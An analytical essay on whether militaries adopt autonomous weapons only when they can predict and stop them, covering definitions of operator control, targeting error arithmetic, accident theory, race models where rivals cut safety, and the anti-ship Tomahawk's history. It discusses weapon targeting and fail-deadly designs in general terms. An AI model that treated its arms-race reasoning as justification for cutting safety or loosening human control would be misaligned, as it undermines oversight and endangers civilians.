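# Predictability and Operator Control as Conditions for Military Adoption of Autonomous Weapons

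## What predictability and operator control mean for a weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Armed forces have owned such weapons for decades. Many air-defence systems have automatic modes for shooting down incoming missiles. Since the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy, a small expendable aircraft, has been able to search an area for enemy radars and dive on one without an operator. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report from the International Committee of the Red Cross, puts the number of existing weapon systems that could select and attack targets on their own at 49.

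Armed forces have also cancelled, shelved or restricted other weapons of this sort. The usual explanation assumes that militaries adopt autonomous weapons only when they can predict and control them. The US government has made a similar condition a rule. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential order to American defence and intelligence agencies, requires them to ensure that all the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" by design. The order establishes what these agencies should adopt, but whether militaries in fact behave this way is an empirical question.

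The claim is that predictability and control are necessary for adoption, not sufficient, so a controllable weapon that no army wanted is not a counterexample. A weapon that an army used in its autonomous mode, knowing that it could neither foresee nor halt the attacks, would be one. Cases are harder to judge when a military dropped a weapon that worried its commanders but was also late and expensive and had no clear purpose.

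### What the person does in one engagement

Suppose a commander wants to destroy an air-defence battery's radar and sends a loitering munition, an expendable armed aircraft that searches or waits over an area before striking. A person or a machine must search the area, detect a radar signal, identify its source as an enemy radar, decide to attack it, and strike it. There may also be reason to call off the attack before impact. Weapons differ in which of these steps they leave to a person.

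| Step | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised | Autonomous, unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, detect, identify | Weapon, person or both | Weapon | Weapon |
| Decide on the target | Person | Weapon | Weapon |
| Strike | Weapon, on the person's choice | Weapon | Weapon |
| Stop | Depends on the design | Person can intervene | Only limits set before launch |

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Software may do nearly everything else: find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot, and guide the munition. The White House has since ordered the department to update the directive.

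An operator who selects a target may still be unable to call the weapon back. The department counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, including those that lock on to a target after launch, if crews use tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when the missile's seeker switches on. The operator's choice therefore depends partly on predicting what the seeker will detect, so the definition already requires some predictability.

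That forecast gets harder when the operator selects a group. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article on the American rules, describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to hide. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is hard to say whether the operator or the software has selected the targets.

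An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let an operator intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. It still selects and attacks targets without further input. Almost all the autonomous weapons the ICRC reviewed had real-time human supervision. Specialists often describe the human's role as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop.

The same weapon can fall into more than one category. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the survey from which the Red Cross took its count, describe the Harpy as wholly autonomous after launch. Its successor, the Harop, can also fly with an operator who watches the target and can abort until a few seconds before impact. Procedure can also lead soldiers to use a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. The Altius, a drone made by the American company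 Anduril, can run an entire mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, an operator must still make the final decision on each target.

Other definitions of "autonomous weapon" would change which cases count. In 2017 Britain's defence ministry reserved the term for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent", which rules out the Harpy and probably every other weapon in service at the time. Under that definition militaries had adopted almost no autonomous weapons, so the claim would be nearly impossible to refute. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses a broader definition and treats the software that fuses sensor feeds and picks targets as a weapon system in its own right. The American definitions, which depend on who selects the target, fit existing munitions better than either.

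### Reliability, robustness, predictability and control

A commander may distrust a weapon because it lacks reliability or robustness, among other reasons. The White House defines reliability as a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness is its ability to maintain a level of performance across varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. Suppose a radar-hunting munition finds its target in 95 of 100 trials over a desert range. It is fairly reliable under those conditions, but the trials don't show whether it is robust enough to do as well in heavy rain or against an enemy who sets out decoys. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, warns that autonomous systems will suffer some failures that are both inevitable and impossible to anticipate.

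The memorandum does not define predictability. The ICRC defines it as how a system will perform in a particular circumstance, as distinct from reliability, which measures how often the system fails. Its example is the anti-personnel landmine. A good mine is reliable because it goes off every time something heavy enough presses on it, and anyone can explain the mechanism. But the soldier who buries it does not know who will step on it, or when. The ICRC therefore separates predictability in a narrow sense, knowing how a weapon works, from predictability in a broad sense, knowing the outcome of using it.

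A munition can be completely reliable without being broadly predictable. In a hypothetical search area with four enemy radars, one of them beside a school, a munition always destroys the first radar to switch on. Its reliability is 100 per cent. If each radar is equally likely to switch on first, the commander has a one in four chance of naming the target correctly, and there is the same chance of an explosion beside the school. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) makes the related point that the predictability problem covers correct outcomes as well as incorrect ones. The hypothetical strike is a correct outcome in this sense, because the munition does exactly what its designers intended, even though the commander could not predict the target.

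The reverse case is easier for a commander to accept. Suppose a different munition flies to coordinates that an operator has chosen, but three in ten fall harmlessly short. If the failures are independent, a commander who sends four has a better than 99 per cent chance that at least one arrives (1 − 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.992). Launching more munitions compensates for these failures, but not for uncertainty about whom a weapon will hit, because each extra launch carries the same uncertainty. This is a reason to expect militaries to tolerate unreliable weapons more than unpredictable ones, though it does not show that they do.

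People easily mistake understandability for predictability. Arthur Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, treats them as separate requirements. An AI system should do what its users expect, and it should do so for reasons they can understand. A neural network that recognises tanks in images might be reliable enough for its users to predict its answers, even though none of them can say what in the image produced a given answer. The landmine is the opposite case, since people understand its mechanism but cannot foresee its victims. Understandability is close to the Red Cross's narrow sense of predictability, since both concern the process inside the machine. It matters to a commander mostly when conditions change, because someone who knows why a weapon worked in the desert has some basis for guessing whether it will work in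 a town.

The White House divides control into steerability and controllability. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, which for a munition is largely the designers' work. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. The ICRC is more exacting and says the operator needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for doing so, such as a radio link or a physical switch. Operators often have too little time. If a missile flying at 300 metres a second appears 10 kilometres away, a ship's crew has 33 seconds to work out whether it is a missile at all. Air-defence systems with an off switch have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate them.

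A weapon can also be predictable and impossible to stop. A gun crew that fires a shell at surveyed coordinates knows roughly where it will land but cannot recall it, and armies have accepted this for centuries. The claim is more plausible if predictability and control are partial substitutes, so that a military will accept little control after launch if it can foresee the result well enough, and less foresight if someone can step in. Ordinary artillery counts against a stricter version, in which every weapon must be both foreseeable before launch and stoppable afterwards.

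Operator control can only partly substitute for predictability. The ICRC observes that a supervisor has to know how a system is likely to behave in order to judge when to intervene, so an operator who can stop a weapon but doesn't know what to expect from it has less control than it might appear. Predictability depends on where and how people use a weapon as well as on its design. A munition that searches for ships' radars may be quite predictable for one hour over an empty stretch of sea, but much less so for six hours off a busy port. Commanders can therefore make a weapon more predictable by limiting the area, the duration and the types of target. These limits also make it less useful, since a munition that may search only a small area for an hour will miss any targets outside it.

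### Adopting a weapon, and the ways of not adopting it

A military adopts an autonomous weapon through a series of decisions, and it can stop at any of them. It decides whether to fund development, buy the weapon, field it, and then permit commanders to use the autonomous mode, perhaps only in certain places or against certain targets. For the Department of Defense, fielding means making the weapon available for operational use rather than for testing, exercises or experiments. The Harop has reached the last stage in a limited way. As far as Boulanin and Verbruggen could establish, its autonomous mode seems to be reserved for missions against air defences.

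Refusal means a military declines to develop or buy a proposed weapon. Cancellation ends a programme before the weapon reaches units. Withdrawal takes a fielded weapon, or its autonomous version, out of service. Restriction keeps the weapon but forbids or limits the use of its autonomous mode.

A military's decision to restrict a weapon reveals more about its motives than a decision to cancel one. A military that restricts a weapon has already paid for the hardware and still has a use for it, so its reason is more likely to be concern about the autonomous mode or its legality than expense or lost purpose. Any of these reasons could explain a cancellation.

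### Explanations that compete with the claim

Cost is the most ordinary other reason for a military to reject an autonomous weapon. The US Department of Defense spent $20 billion between 2003 and 2009 on Future Combat Systems, a plan for networked teams of drones, ground robots and crewed vehicles, and ended it early because of cost overruns. The overruns explain that decision without a theory of operator control. Evidence for this kind of explanation would be a budget document, or a cheaper autonomous weapon that the same service bought instead.

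Technical failures need more careful interpretation because they overlap with unpredictability. Some clearly have nothing to do with control. The American military shelved an unarmed robotic pack mule because its engine was too noisy and a quiet electric version could carry only 40 of the required 400 pounds. But the Department of Defense's broad definition of failure also includes jamming, decoys, human error and unanticipated battlefield situations. An official who writes that a weapon "failed" may mean that it fell short of its range or that it attacked the wrong vehicle. Only the second kind of failure supports the claim that adoption depends on predictability and control.

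A military may also reject an autonomous weapon because the mission for it has disappeared or never arose. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that many countries saw little immediate value in autonomous combat operations in 2017 because a war between modern militaries did not seem credible to them. If a service gave up an autonomous weapon at the same time as the crewed aircraft and guided missiles it used for the same task, the more likely reason is that it no longer needed to do the task.

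An arms treaty can force a military to give up a weapon regardless of what the military thinks of it. The 1997 Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention is the clearest example, though a complicated one, because the ICRC traces the ban to the fact that no one could predict who would trigger a mine. Unpredictability therefore contributed to the ban, but through harm to civilians and diplomatic pressure. A general who gives up mines because the government has signed a treaty has not necessarily judged them too hard to control.

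The remaining possible explanation is rivalry between services and attachment to established roles within them. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the US Air Force was sceptical of drone swarms while the Navy was enthusiastic, although both were considering the same technology. They also cite a survey in which a third of the participating Air Force pilots said they would rather leave the service than fly a remotely piloted aircraft. A human controls these aircraft, so a lack of operator control can hardly have been the pilots' objection.

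In practice, decisions have several of these causes at once. The same survey of weapons lists four loitering munitions with autonomous attack modes, from the United States, Britain and Germany, that never got past research and development. It attributes this to a combination of technical trouble, cost and controversy over autonomous targeting.

Several kinds of evidence can help separate the causes. Theory can show when a commander is better off refusing a weapon. Programme records give the order of events and the reasons officials wrote down, but they omit weapons that nobody dared to propose. Accident inquiries can establish whether operators had the information and time to intervene, and later records can show whether the military changed the weapon. Official rules set out what a military requires before it fields a weapon, and waivers show which of those requirements it will drop. Test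 results measure performance under known conditions, but a bad result does not always prevent adoption. The US Air Force deployed the Predator drone after it had failed its operational tests. Surveys and experiments can vary predictability or control while holding cost and mission fixed, which no historical case allows, but they ask people about weapons they will not have to use. Wartime use comes closest to showing what commanders will accept when waiting is dangerous, provided that someone can establish which mode the weapon was in. That is still disputed for the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya.

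## Theory: why a military would refuse a weapon it cannot predict, and why it might not

A weapon that nobody can fully predict may still be worth having. It will destroy some enemy targets, which is the gain, and hit some friendly, neutral or civilian ones, which is the loss. A military also has other ways to do the job: a semi-autonomous version of the same weapon, a crewed aircraft, or leaving the target alone. If prices are equal, it does best to choose weapon A over its best alternative B when

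G(A) − L(A) > G(B) − L(B)

where G is the expected military gain and L the expected loss from unintended engagements. The loss is roughly N × p × h: the number of times the weapon meets something it should not attack, the chance that it attacks, and the harm that follows.

The sociologist Charles Perrow recommended this kind of comparison for dangerous technologies in general. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, applies it to weapons and adds that militaries must also count the risk of not having the weapon.

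The inequality does not make predictability or control strictly necessary. An unpredictable weapon has a larger p, or one that nobody can estimate, and a weapon that nobody can stop has a larger h. A large enough gain can outweigh either. So theory supports the usual explanation only where the losses are large compared with the gain, or where militaries don't reason this way.

### A good seeker in a crowded sea

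When real targets are rare, even a weapon with a low error rate can hit the wrong target more often than the right one. Suppose a munition searches an area of sea holding 100 ships, 2 of them hostile and 98 neutral. Its seeker accepts 95 per cent of hostile ships as targets and mistakenly accepts 5 per cent of neutral ones. On average it accepts 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 hostile ships and 98 × 0.05 = 4.9 neutral ships, so 72 per cent of the ships it accepts are neutral. If the munition dives on the first ship it accepts, it has about a seven in ten chance of hitting a neutral one, even though its seeker is 95 per cent accurate.

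| Situation | Hostile ships accepted | Neutral ships accepted | Neutral share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ships, 2 hostile | 1.90 | 4.90 | 72% |
| A tenth of that area, picked at random (average) | 0.19 | 0.49 | 72% |
| A tenth of that area, known to hold both hostile ships (10 ships in all) | 1.90 | 0.40 | 17% |
| 100 ships, with a second independent check | 1.81 | 0.25 | 12% |

Shrinking the search area makes a ship the weapon accepts as a target more likely to be hostile only if the commander has some reason to think the hostile ships are in the smaller area. If the commander picks a tenth of the sea at random, the weapon meets, on average, a tenth of the neutral ships and a tenth of the hostile ones, so mistaken and correct attacks fall in the same proportion.

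Information about a ship's position quickly becomes outdated. A ship steaming at 20 knots could be anywhere within 10 nautical miles of its last known position after half an hour, and within 40 after two hours. The search area is then 16 times as large and, if traffic is evenly spread, holds 16 times as many neutral ships. Any long-range missile that must find a moving ship on arrival has this problem, as the US Navy's anti-ship Tomahawk did.

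A better seeker would also help, but to bring the neutral share down to 10 per cent in the original area, it could accept only about 0.2 per cent of neutral ships instead of 5 per cent.

Having a person check each target before the strike can also lower the share of neutral ships among those struck. Suppose an operator reviews the ships that the seeker has accepted, approves 95 per cent of the hostile ones and 5 per cent of the neutral ones, and makes mistakes independently of the seeker. The neutral share drops to 12 per cent. But independence is a strong assumption. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes flight-simulator experiments in which people using very good but imperfect automation missed problems that it failed to flag, and followed it even when their training suggested that the aircraft was in danger. This is called automation bias. If the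 operator approves whatever the seeker proposes, the neutral share stays at 72 per cent.

To compare gain and loss using these figures, let each hostile ship destroyed add 1 to the weapon's value to the military and each neutral ship hit subtract c, and assume the weapon has enough munitions to attack every accepted ship. The weapon is then worth 1.9 − 4.9c without an operator and about 1.8 − 0.25c with a careful one. The operator causes the weapon to miss a few targets but prevents most of the mistakes, so the military should want one if avoiding a hit on a neutral ship matters at least about a fiftieth as much to it as destroying a hostile one.

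If the enemy jams nine datalinks in ten, and a munition without a link holds its fire, the value of the supervised weapon falls to about 0.18 − 0.02c. The unsupervised weapon then becomes the better choice for any military that sets c below about 0.35. Above about 0.39, the unsupervised weapon does more harm than good, and the military should leave it unused however bad the jamming gets. Two commanders with the same weapon and the same test data could therefore make different decisions, each consistent, because they set c differently.

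### How much harm a fault can do before someone stops it

So far the seeker has worked as its designers expected, but Scharre is more concerned with what happens when it does not. His measure is damage potential, the harm a faulty system could do before an operator corrects it. That harm grows with the size of the warhead, the amount of ammunition, the speed of the attacks, the area the weapon can reach, and the time a person takes to notice the fault and act.

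His example compares four radar-hunting weapons that could share the same seeker. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its crew has chosen. Its seeker could mistake a civilian transmitter for an enemy radar only if the transmitter was within its narrow view during those minutes. The Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so the same fault gives it far more chances to hit a wrong target, though each Harpy can hit only one. A hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles could stay up for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. If the same drone needed a person's approval before each launch, it would be about as dangerous as the HARM.

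Identical software is a further problem because a flaw in one weapon is probably present in all of them, so many could fail at once. Thousands of soldiers are unlikely to make the same error on the same day.

Suppose an army fires 100 munitions that each have a 1 per cent chance of attacking a friendly vehicle. If the failures are independent, the army should expect one such attack, and the chance of ten or more is below one in ten million. If a single shared flaw causes all the failures, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 munitions attack friendly vehicles. The expected number of attacks is still one, but an army that can absorb the loss of one vehicle may not be able to absorb the loss of 100. Scharre's argument therefore depends on harm rising faster than the number of mistakes, which seems right for a battle but less obviously right for a long campaign.

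There are two objections to this argument. Soldiers with the same training and displays can also make the same mistake, so their errors are not fully independent. And engineers who find a shared flaw can correct the whole fleet with one update, which is much easier than retraining an army. Neither point does much to reduce the harm in the hours before anyone finds the flaw. Scharre thinks crews limited the damage when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, because they could halt the system before it fired again.

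Rare failures also add up. If a weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing on a friendly aircraft each time it encounters one, it will make about 300 such attacks over three million encounters.

### Accidents that nobody can put a number on

The comparison needs a value for p, and Perrow's work suggests that for some weapons nobody will have one. His normal accident theory concerns systems that are both complex, meaning their parts interact in ways the designers did not foresee, and tightly coupled, meaning one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that serious accidents in such systems are rare but inevitable over a long enough period.

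His textbook case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off the pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. A relief valve then opened to let off pressure and stuck. All this took 13 seconds. The operators could intervene throughout, but they did not understand the state of the plant. They took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one.

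Estimates of such risks can differ enormously. After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. For a weapon that flies 10,000 missions, the first estimate implies about 100 disasters and the second probably none. An official can therefore make the comparison come out either way by choosing which estimate to use.

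High-reliability theorists reply that some organisations run dangerous systems for decades with few accidents because they train people well, expect failure and study near misses. Scharre's example is the US Navy's submarine force. Between 1915 and 1963, the navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. After the Thresher sank in 1963, the navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme of checks on design, materials, construction and testing. Over the next 40 years it lost one more, the Scorpion, which it had not certified under the programme.

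Scharre doubts that all the units and countries that might use autonomous weapons could copy this. Russian submarines, for example, have had far more accidents than American ones. An enemy will also try to make autonomous weapons fail, by sending false signals or exploiting patterns in their behaviour, and even a perfect peacetime safety record would not show that a weapon can withstand such attempts.

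But normal accident theory is about accidents, not what militaries buy. Navies kept their submarines despite the sinkings because they wanted them. Perrow allowed that people might respond to a dangerous system by living with the risk, shutting it down or redesigning it, and the US Navy chose to redesign. Even a long series of accidents is therefore weak grounds for expecting a military to give up a weapon it values.

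### What commanders have to lose

A commander who would be personally blamed for a wrong strike may refuse an autonomous weapon even if its expected gain exceeds its expected loss. Officers are responsible for each target they approve. When they release an autonomous weapon, they are responsible for the release, but engineers and programmers have in effect chosen the targets. Defense One's 2015 commentary *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* argues that this threatens the core of the military profession, which is expertise in deciding when to use force. The same arrangement might also lead some officers to accept the weapon, because they could blame the software for a wrong strike.

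Friendly fire can kill soldiers and also weaken the survivors' trust in the weapon. Horowitz and colleagues cite forecasting experiments in which, after a mistake, people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human. If soldiers react the same way, a weapon that has killed their own side may become useless to the commander because nobody will want to work near it, even if the fault was rare and engineers have fixed it.

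Commanders also build plans around what each unit and weapon will do. A drone that doesn't follow its orders can wreck a plan without firing, because troops have to avoid its area as they would a minefield. Rajan and Badman (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, count poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among the risks to military effectiveness. Even an army concerned only with its own interests would therefore have some reason to insist on predictability, which serves military usefulness as well as safety.

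All of these reasons depend on what officers believe about a weapon, and those beliefs may be wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) describes "hype periods", when people think a technology works better than it does, and later "trust gaps", when it works better than they think. Horowitz is writing about nuclear forces, but the point is general. A military could refuse a predictable weapon, or adopt an erratic one that it believes is predictable. In both cases the decision would be based on perceived predictability, which test results alone would not reveal.

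### When competition rewards the risk

The first reason to expect adoption anyway is competition with rivals. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model how far teams racing to build the first powerful AI would cut safety to win. They think the model also applies to other technology races with a large prize for the winner. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

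Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε. It stops cutting when the two effects balance, at se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose s = 0.5, and the race has a 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster. With five teams the chance is 80 per cent. If there are two teams and enmity falls to 0.5, both take every precaution. Knowledge makes things worse in the fully hostile two-team race: when each team knows its own capability, or everyone's, the risk rises from a half to two thirds.

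The model fits weapons only loosely. An army that fields a loitering munition second can still use it, unlike a losing team in the model. A disaster in the model ruins both sides equally, but a weapon that attacks its owner's troops also helps the enemy, so an army has more reason to be careful than a team does. It has less reason when the victims are civilians, whose deaths may do little harm to either competitor. Still, as in the model, more rivals, more hostility and a bigger reward for speed should all lead to less testing.

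*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that military spending on AI did not amount to an arms race at the time, but warns that the perception of one could lead militaries to field unsafe systems. It also gives reasons to doubt that militaries are as cautious as they appear. During the development of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, four crashes killed 30 American service members. Under pressure from a funding deadline rather than a rival, the programme had flown only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 of the 30. The Department of Defense continued the programme despite the crashes. However, a service that accepts deaths in training might still refuse a weapon that picks the wrong target.

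Horowitz's argument in *When Speed Kills* is based on two features of autonomous weapons, which GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarises as greater operational speed and less human control over battlefield choices. The two are connected because having a person approve each shot slows the weapon down. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, asked how America should respond if its competitors' machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad". Speed is also an argument for restraint. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz has warned that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker defeat as well as a quicker victory.

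In missile defence, the need for speed has clearly outweighed the need for human approval of each shot. Scharre counts more than 30 countries with operator-supervised air-defence systems, which they use because a large salvo would overwhelm a crew that had to approve every shot. But militaries limit these systems to protecting crewed ships, vehicles and bases. The systems fire at objects, not people, and the crew can physically switch them off. This looks more like a bargain than a race, with the military giving up some control where the targets are distinctive and the alternative is being hit.

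Jamming creates another problem for operator control by making it unreliable, so designers must decide in advance what a weapon does when it loses its link. A "fail-safe" weapon attacks only targets that a person has already approved, while a "fail-deadly" one finds and attacks its own. Scharre is not convinced that militaries need fail-deadly weapons for attack, because a person in a nearby aircraft could still approve targets over a short-range link that resists jamming. That answer is reasonable only for an air force that has such aircraft and can risk them. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) attributes drone autonomy in Ukraine to jamming and the technology race, although stated Ukrainian policy keeps final decisions with people.

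Desperation should also make a military more willing to accept an unpredictable weapon. Scharre expects military underdogs, and states whose survival is at stake, to take bigger operational risks. Horowitz and colleagues predict that the less a state trusts its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, the more willing it will be to automate its nuclear forces. Applying this to conventional weapons is an extrapolation, but the logic is the same, since the state would be worse off without the risky weapon.

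Finally, some militaries care little about whom they hit. In the shipping example, c is then close to zero, and the weapon without an operator is slightly better even when the datalink works perfectly, because the operator sometimes rejects a real target. Such a military still has to pay for the munitions it wastes on neutral ships, and it still wants to avoid losing its own ships. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) also argues that replacing soldiers with machines lowers an attacker's casualties and so makes an offensive war politically easier. If so, an attacker gains more from adopting autonomous weapons, even if they are no more predictable.

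### Predictions that separate the theories

The comparison of gain and loss can fit almost any decision if the analyst chooses the values of c and G after the decision is known. The theories can be tested where they imply different decisions about the same weapon.

If predictability matters, a military that already owns a weapon should allow its autonomous mode over empty sea and forbid it near busy shipping. Cost cannot explain such a restriction. Legal advice might, and only the written reasons for the restriction could show whether it came from that advice or from concern about predictability.

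Adding operator control to a rejected weapon is a sharper test of why a military refused it. A datalink and an abort command raise the weapon's price. If the military refused the weapon because nobody could stop it, these additions should change its mind despite the higher price. If the real objection was cost, they should make the weapon less attractive. If the mission had disappeared, they should make no difference.

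If competition drives adoption, a military should field an autonomous weapon soon after its rival does, shortening or waiving tests to do so. A military that insists on predictability would wait for better test results, regardless of what its rival has done. Competition should also lead states that fear defeat to field the weapon earlier than secure states with the same technology.

The most direct test of whether operator control is necessary is what commanders do when the datalink fails in wartime. If control is necessary, they will keep the weapon on the ground or let it abort. If losing control is only one drawback among several, they will let the weapon choose its own targets when the targets are valuable and few bystanders are nearby, and hold it back otherwise. If competitive pressure outweighs every other concern, they will let it choose targets in crowded places too.

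How a military reacts to mistakes can show whose safety it is trying to protect. If it restricts a weapon after it kills friendly troops but not after it kills civilians, it wants control in order to prevent friendly fire, not unintended engagements in general.

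## Weapons that were withdrawn, cancelled or never fielded

The US Navy put the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM) on its ships in 1982 and withdrew it in 1994 without firing one in combat. After launch, the missile could search for a ship and attack it without further instructions from the crew. Its withdrawal is often attributed to poor discrimination, meaning that it was bad at telling lawful enemy targets from civilians, neutrals and friendly forces. But the Navy knew about this problem before it fielded the missile, so a full explanation must also cover why the Navy kept it in service for 12 years.

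### How the anti-ship Tomahawk searched

The TASM was a jet-powered cruise missile with a 1,000-pound warhead and a radar seeker much like that of the Harpoon, the Navy's shorter-range anti-ship missile. *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, a reference page on the missile's variants, describes the attack. The crew fired the missile in the general direction of the target. Some distance short of the ship's expected position, it began to weave from side to side, searching for enemy radar with a passive receiver and using its own radar to lock on to a ship. It then flew in just above the waves, sometimes climbing briefly for a better fix or turning to strike from an unexpected direction.

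The passive receiver was the missile's best means of telling one ship from another. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2*, a blog history that draws heavily on a book by the naval analyst Norman Friedman, explains that the receiver could detect the radar emissions typical of the intended target. This worked only if the target had its radar on. Otherwise, a warship would have looked to the seeker much like a merchant ship of similar size.

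The missile had to search because its long range gave the target time to move. In *Outlaw Shark*, a history of long-range naval targeting, the retired officer Holland writes that the Navy first planned a range of 140 miles. Walter Locke, who ran the programme, extended it because Soviet anti-ship missiles could reach 250 miles. Because of the longer flight, he wanted a search at the end, modelled on what American scout bombers had done at the Battle of Midway. In a test in December 1976, the missile flew 175 nautical miles, searched for another 173, and found a target 240 miles from the launch point. At 500 knots, that search would have taken about 21 minutes.

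Neither the test missile nor the version that entered service had a link to an operator, so the crew could not redirect it or call it back after launch. They could control it only beforehand, by choosing the aim point and the search pattern. Hatch, Luber and Walker report in *Fifty Years of Strike Warfare Research at the Applied Physics Laboratory*, an account from the laboratory that advised the Navy on the missile, that the ship's weapon system also computed a probability of success, which in effect gave the crew a forecast in place of control during flight.

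The TASM was more autonomous when a crew fired it into an area where Soviet ships might be, leaving the missile to select a target, than when they fired it at a warship they were tracking. In a launch at a tracked warship, the crew had selected the target, even if the missile might hit something else.

### Seven hundred square miles of sea

A missile flying at 500 knots takes half an hour to travel 250 nautical miles. In that time, a ship making 30 knots can travel 15 nautical miles in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 707 square nautical miles. A Harpoon fired from 60 nautical miles away at the same speed arrives in about seven minutes, which reduces the circle to about 41 square nautical miles.

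This assumes that the crew knows where the target is at launch, but their own sensors could not locate it at such distances. A large warship's horizon is about 30 miles away and a submarine's about 10. According to an article from the Naval Submarine League, the anti-ship Tomahawk was apparently usable only at ranges under 50 miles without outside help.

Reports of the target's position came to the ship from satellites, patrol aircraft and listening stations. *Before and After Outlaw Shark*, by Hess and Holland, describes exercises in the 1970s and early 1980s in which these reports typically took 20 minutes or more to arrive, with one or at most two updates an hour. The area where the target could be grows quickly as a report ages. Robert Hess had represented the Navy on the committee that set requirements for surveillance satellites.

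| Age of the position report at launch | Distance the target may have moved by the time the missile arrives | Area it could be in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 15 nautical miles | 707 square nautical miles |
| 6 minutes (the quickest delivery in an early trial) | 18 | 1,018 |
| 20 minutes | 25 | 1,963 |
| 60 minutes | 45 | 6,362 |

These areas are upper limits. A ship that does not know it is under attack has no reason to turn and run at full speed, and an estimate of its course would rule out much of the circle. CIMSEC (2024), a naval affairs publication, argues that a warship's movement during a missile's flight usually matters little, because 15 miles is probably within the search area of a single seeker. It makes an exception for missiles with especially long flights, such as the Tomahawk.

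A seeker that can cover the whole circle will also detect the neutral ships in it. Because of the base-rate problem, even a fairly accurate seeker may then lock onto the wrong ship more often than the right one. If there were one neutral ship in every 100 square miles, the circle would hold about 7 with a fresh report and 64 with an hour-old one. The crew could not plan around all these ships because, according to Hess and Holland, the sensors did not detect every vessel near the target that might draw the missile away.

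### What the Navy knew about the problem

Congress's auditors described these weaknesses before the missile entered service. GAO's *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs*, published in 1981, cites a Navy evaluation of tests and fleet exercises in 1978, which found the Navy's ability to detect, classify and target ships beyond the horizon "seriously limited". Ship identification was especially weak. The auditors also complained that the trials had no specific criteria for success and took place under structured conditions. They wanted a more realistic assessment before the Navy decided on production.

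Four years later, Commander Cuccias, a retired naval aviator writing for the U.S. Naval Institute (1985), made the same complaint, asking whether the Navy had spent millions on a missile it could not use at sea because it could not see the target or the neutral ships around it. Cuccias proposed sending out a drone to search by radar and then inspect the ships most likely to be the target with a camera, while a Harrier jet relayed what it found. A ship would launch the Tomahawk only after this search, and the Navy would have to modify the missile beforehand so that it could receive guidance in flight.

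The only figures on how often the missile might have hit the wrong ship come from a 1980s simulation, which Naval Gazing reports without identifying the study. Of 139 missiles fired, 17 (12 per cent) hit the intended target, while the Navy wanted 90 per cent to do so. Another 53 hit other enemy ships, 8 hit neutral ships, and the remaining 61 presumably hit nothing.

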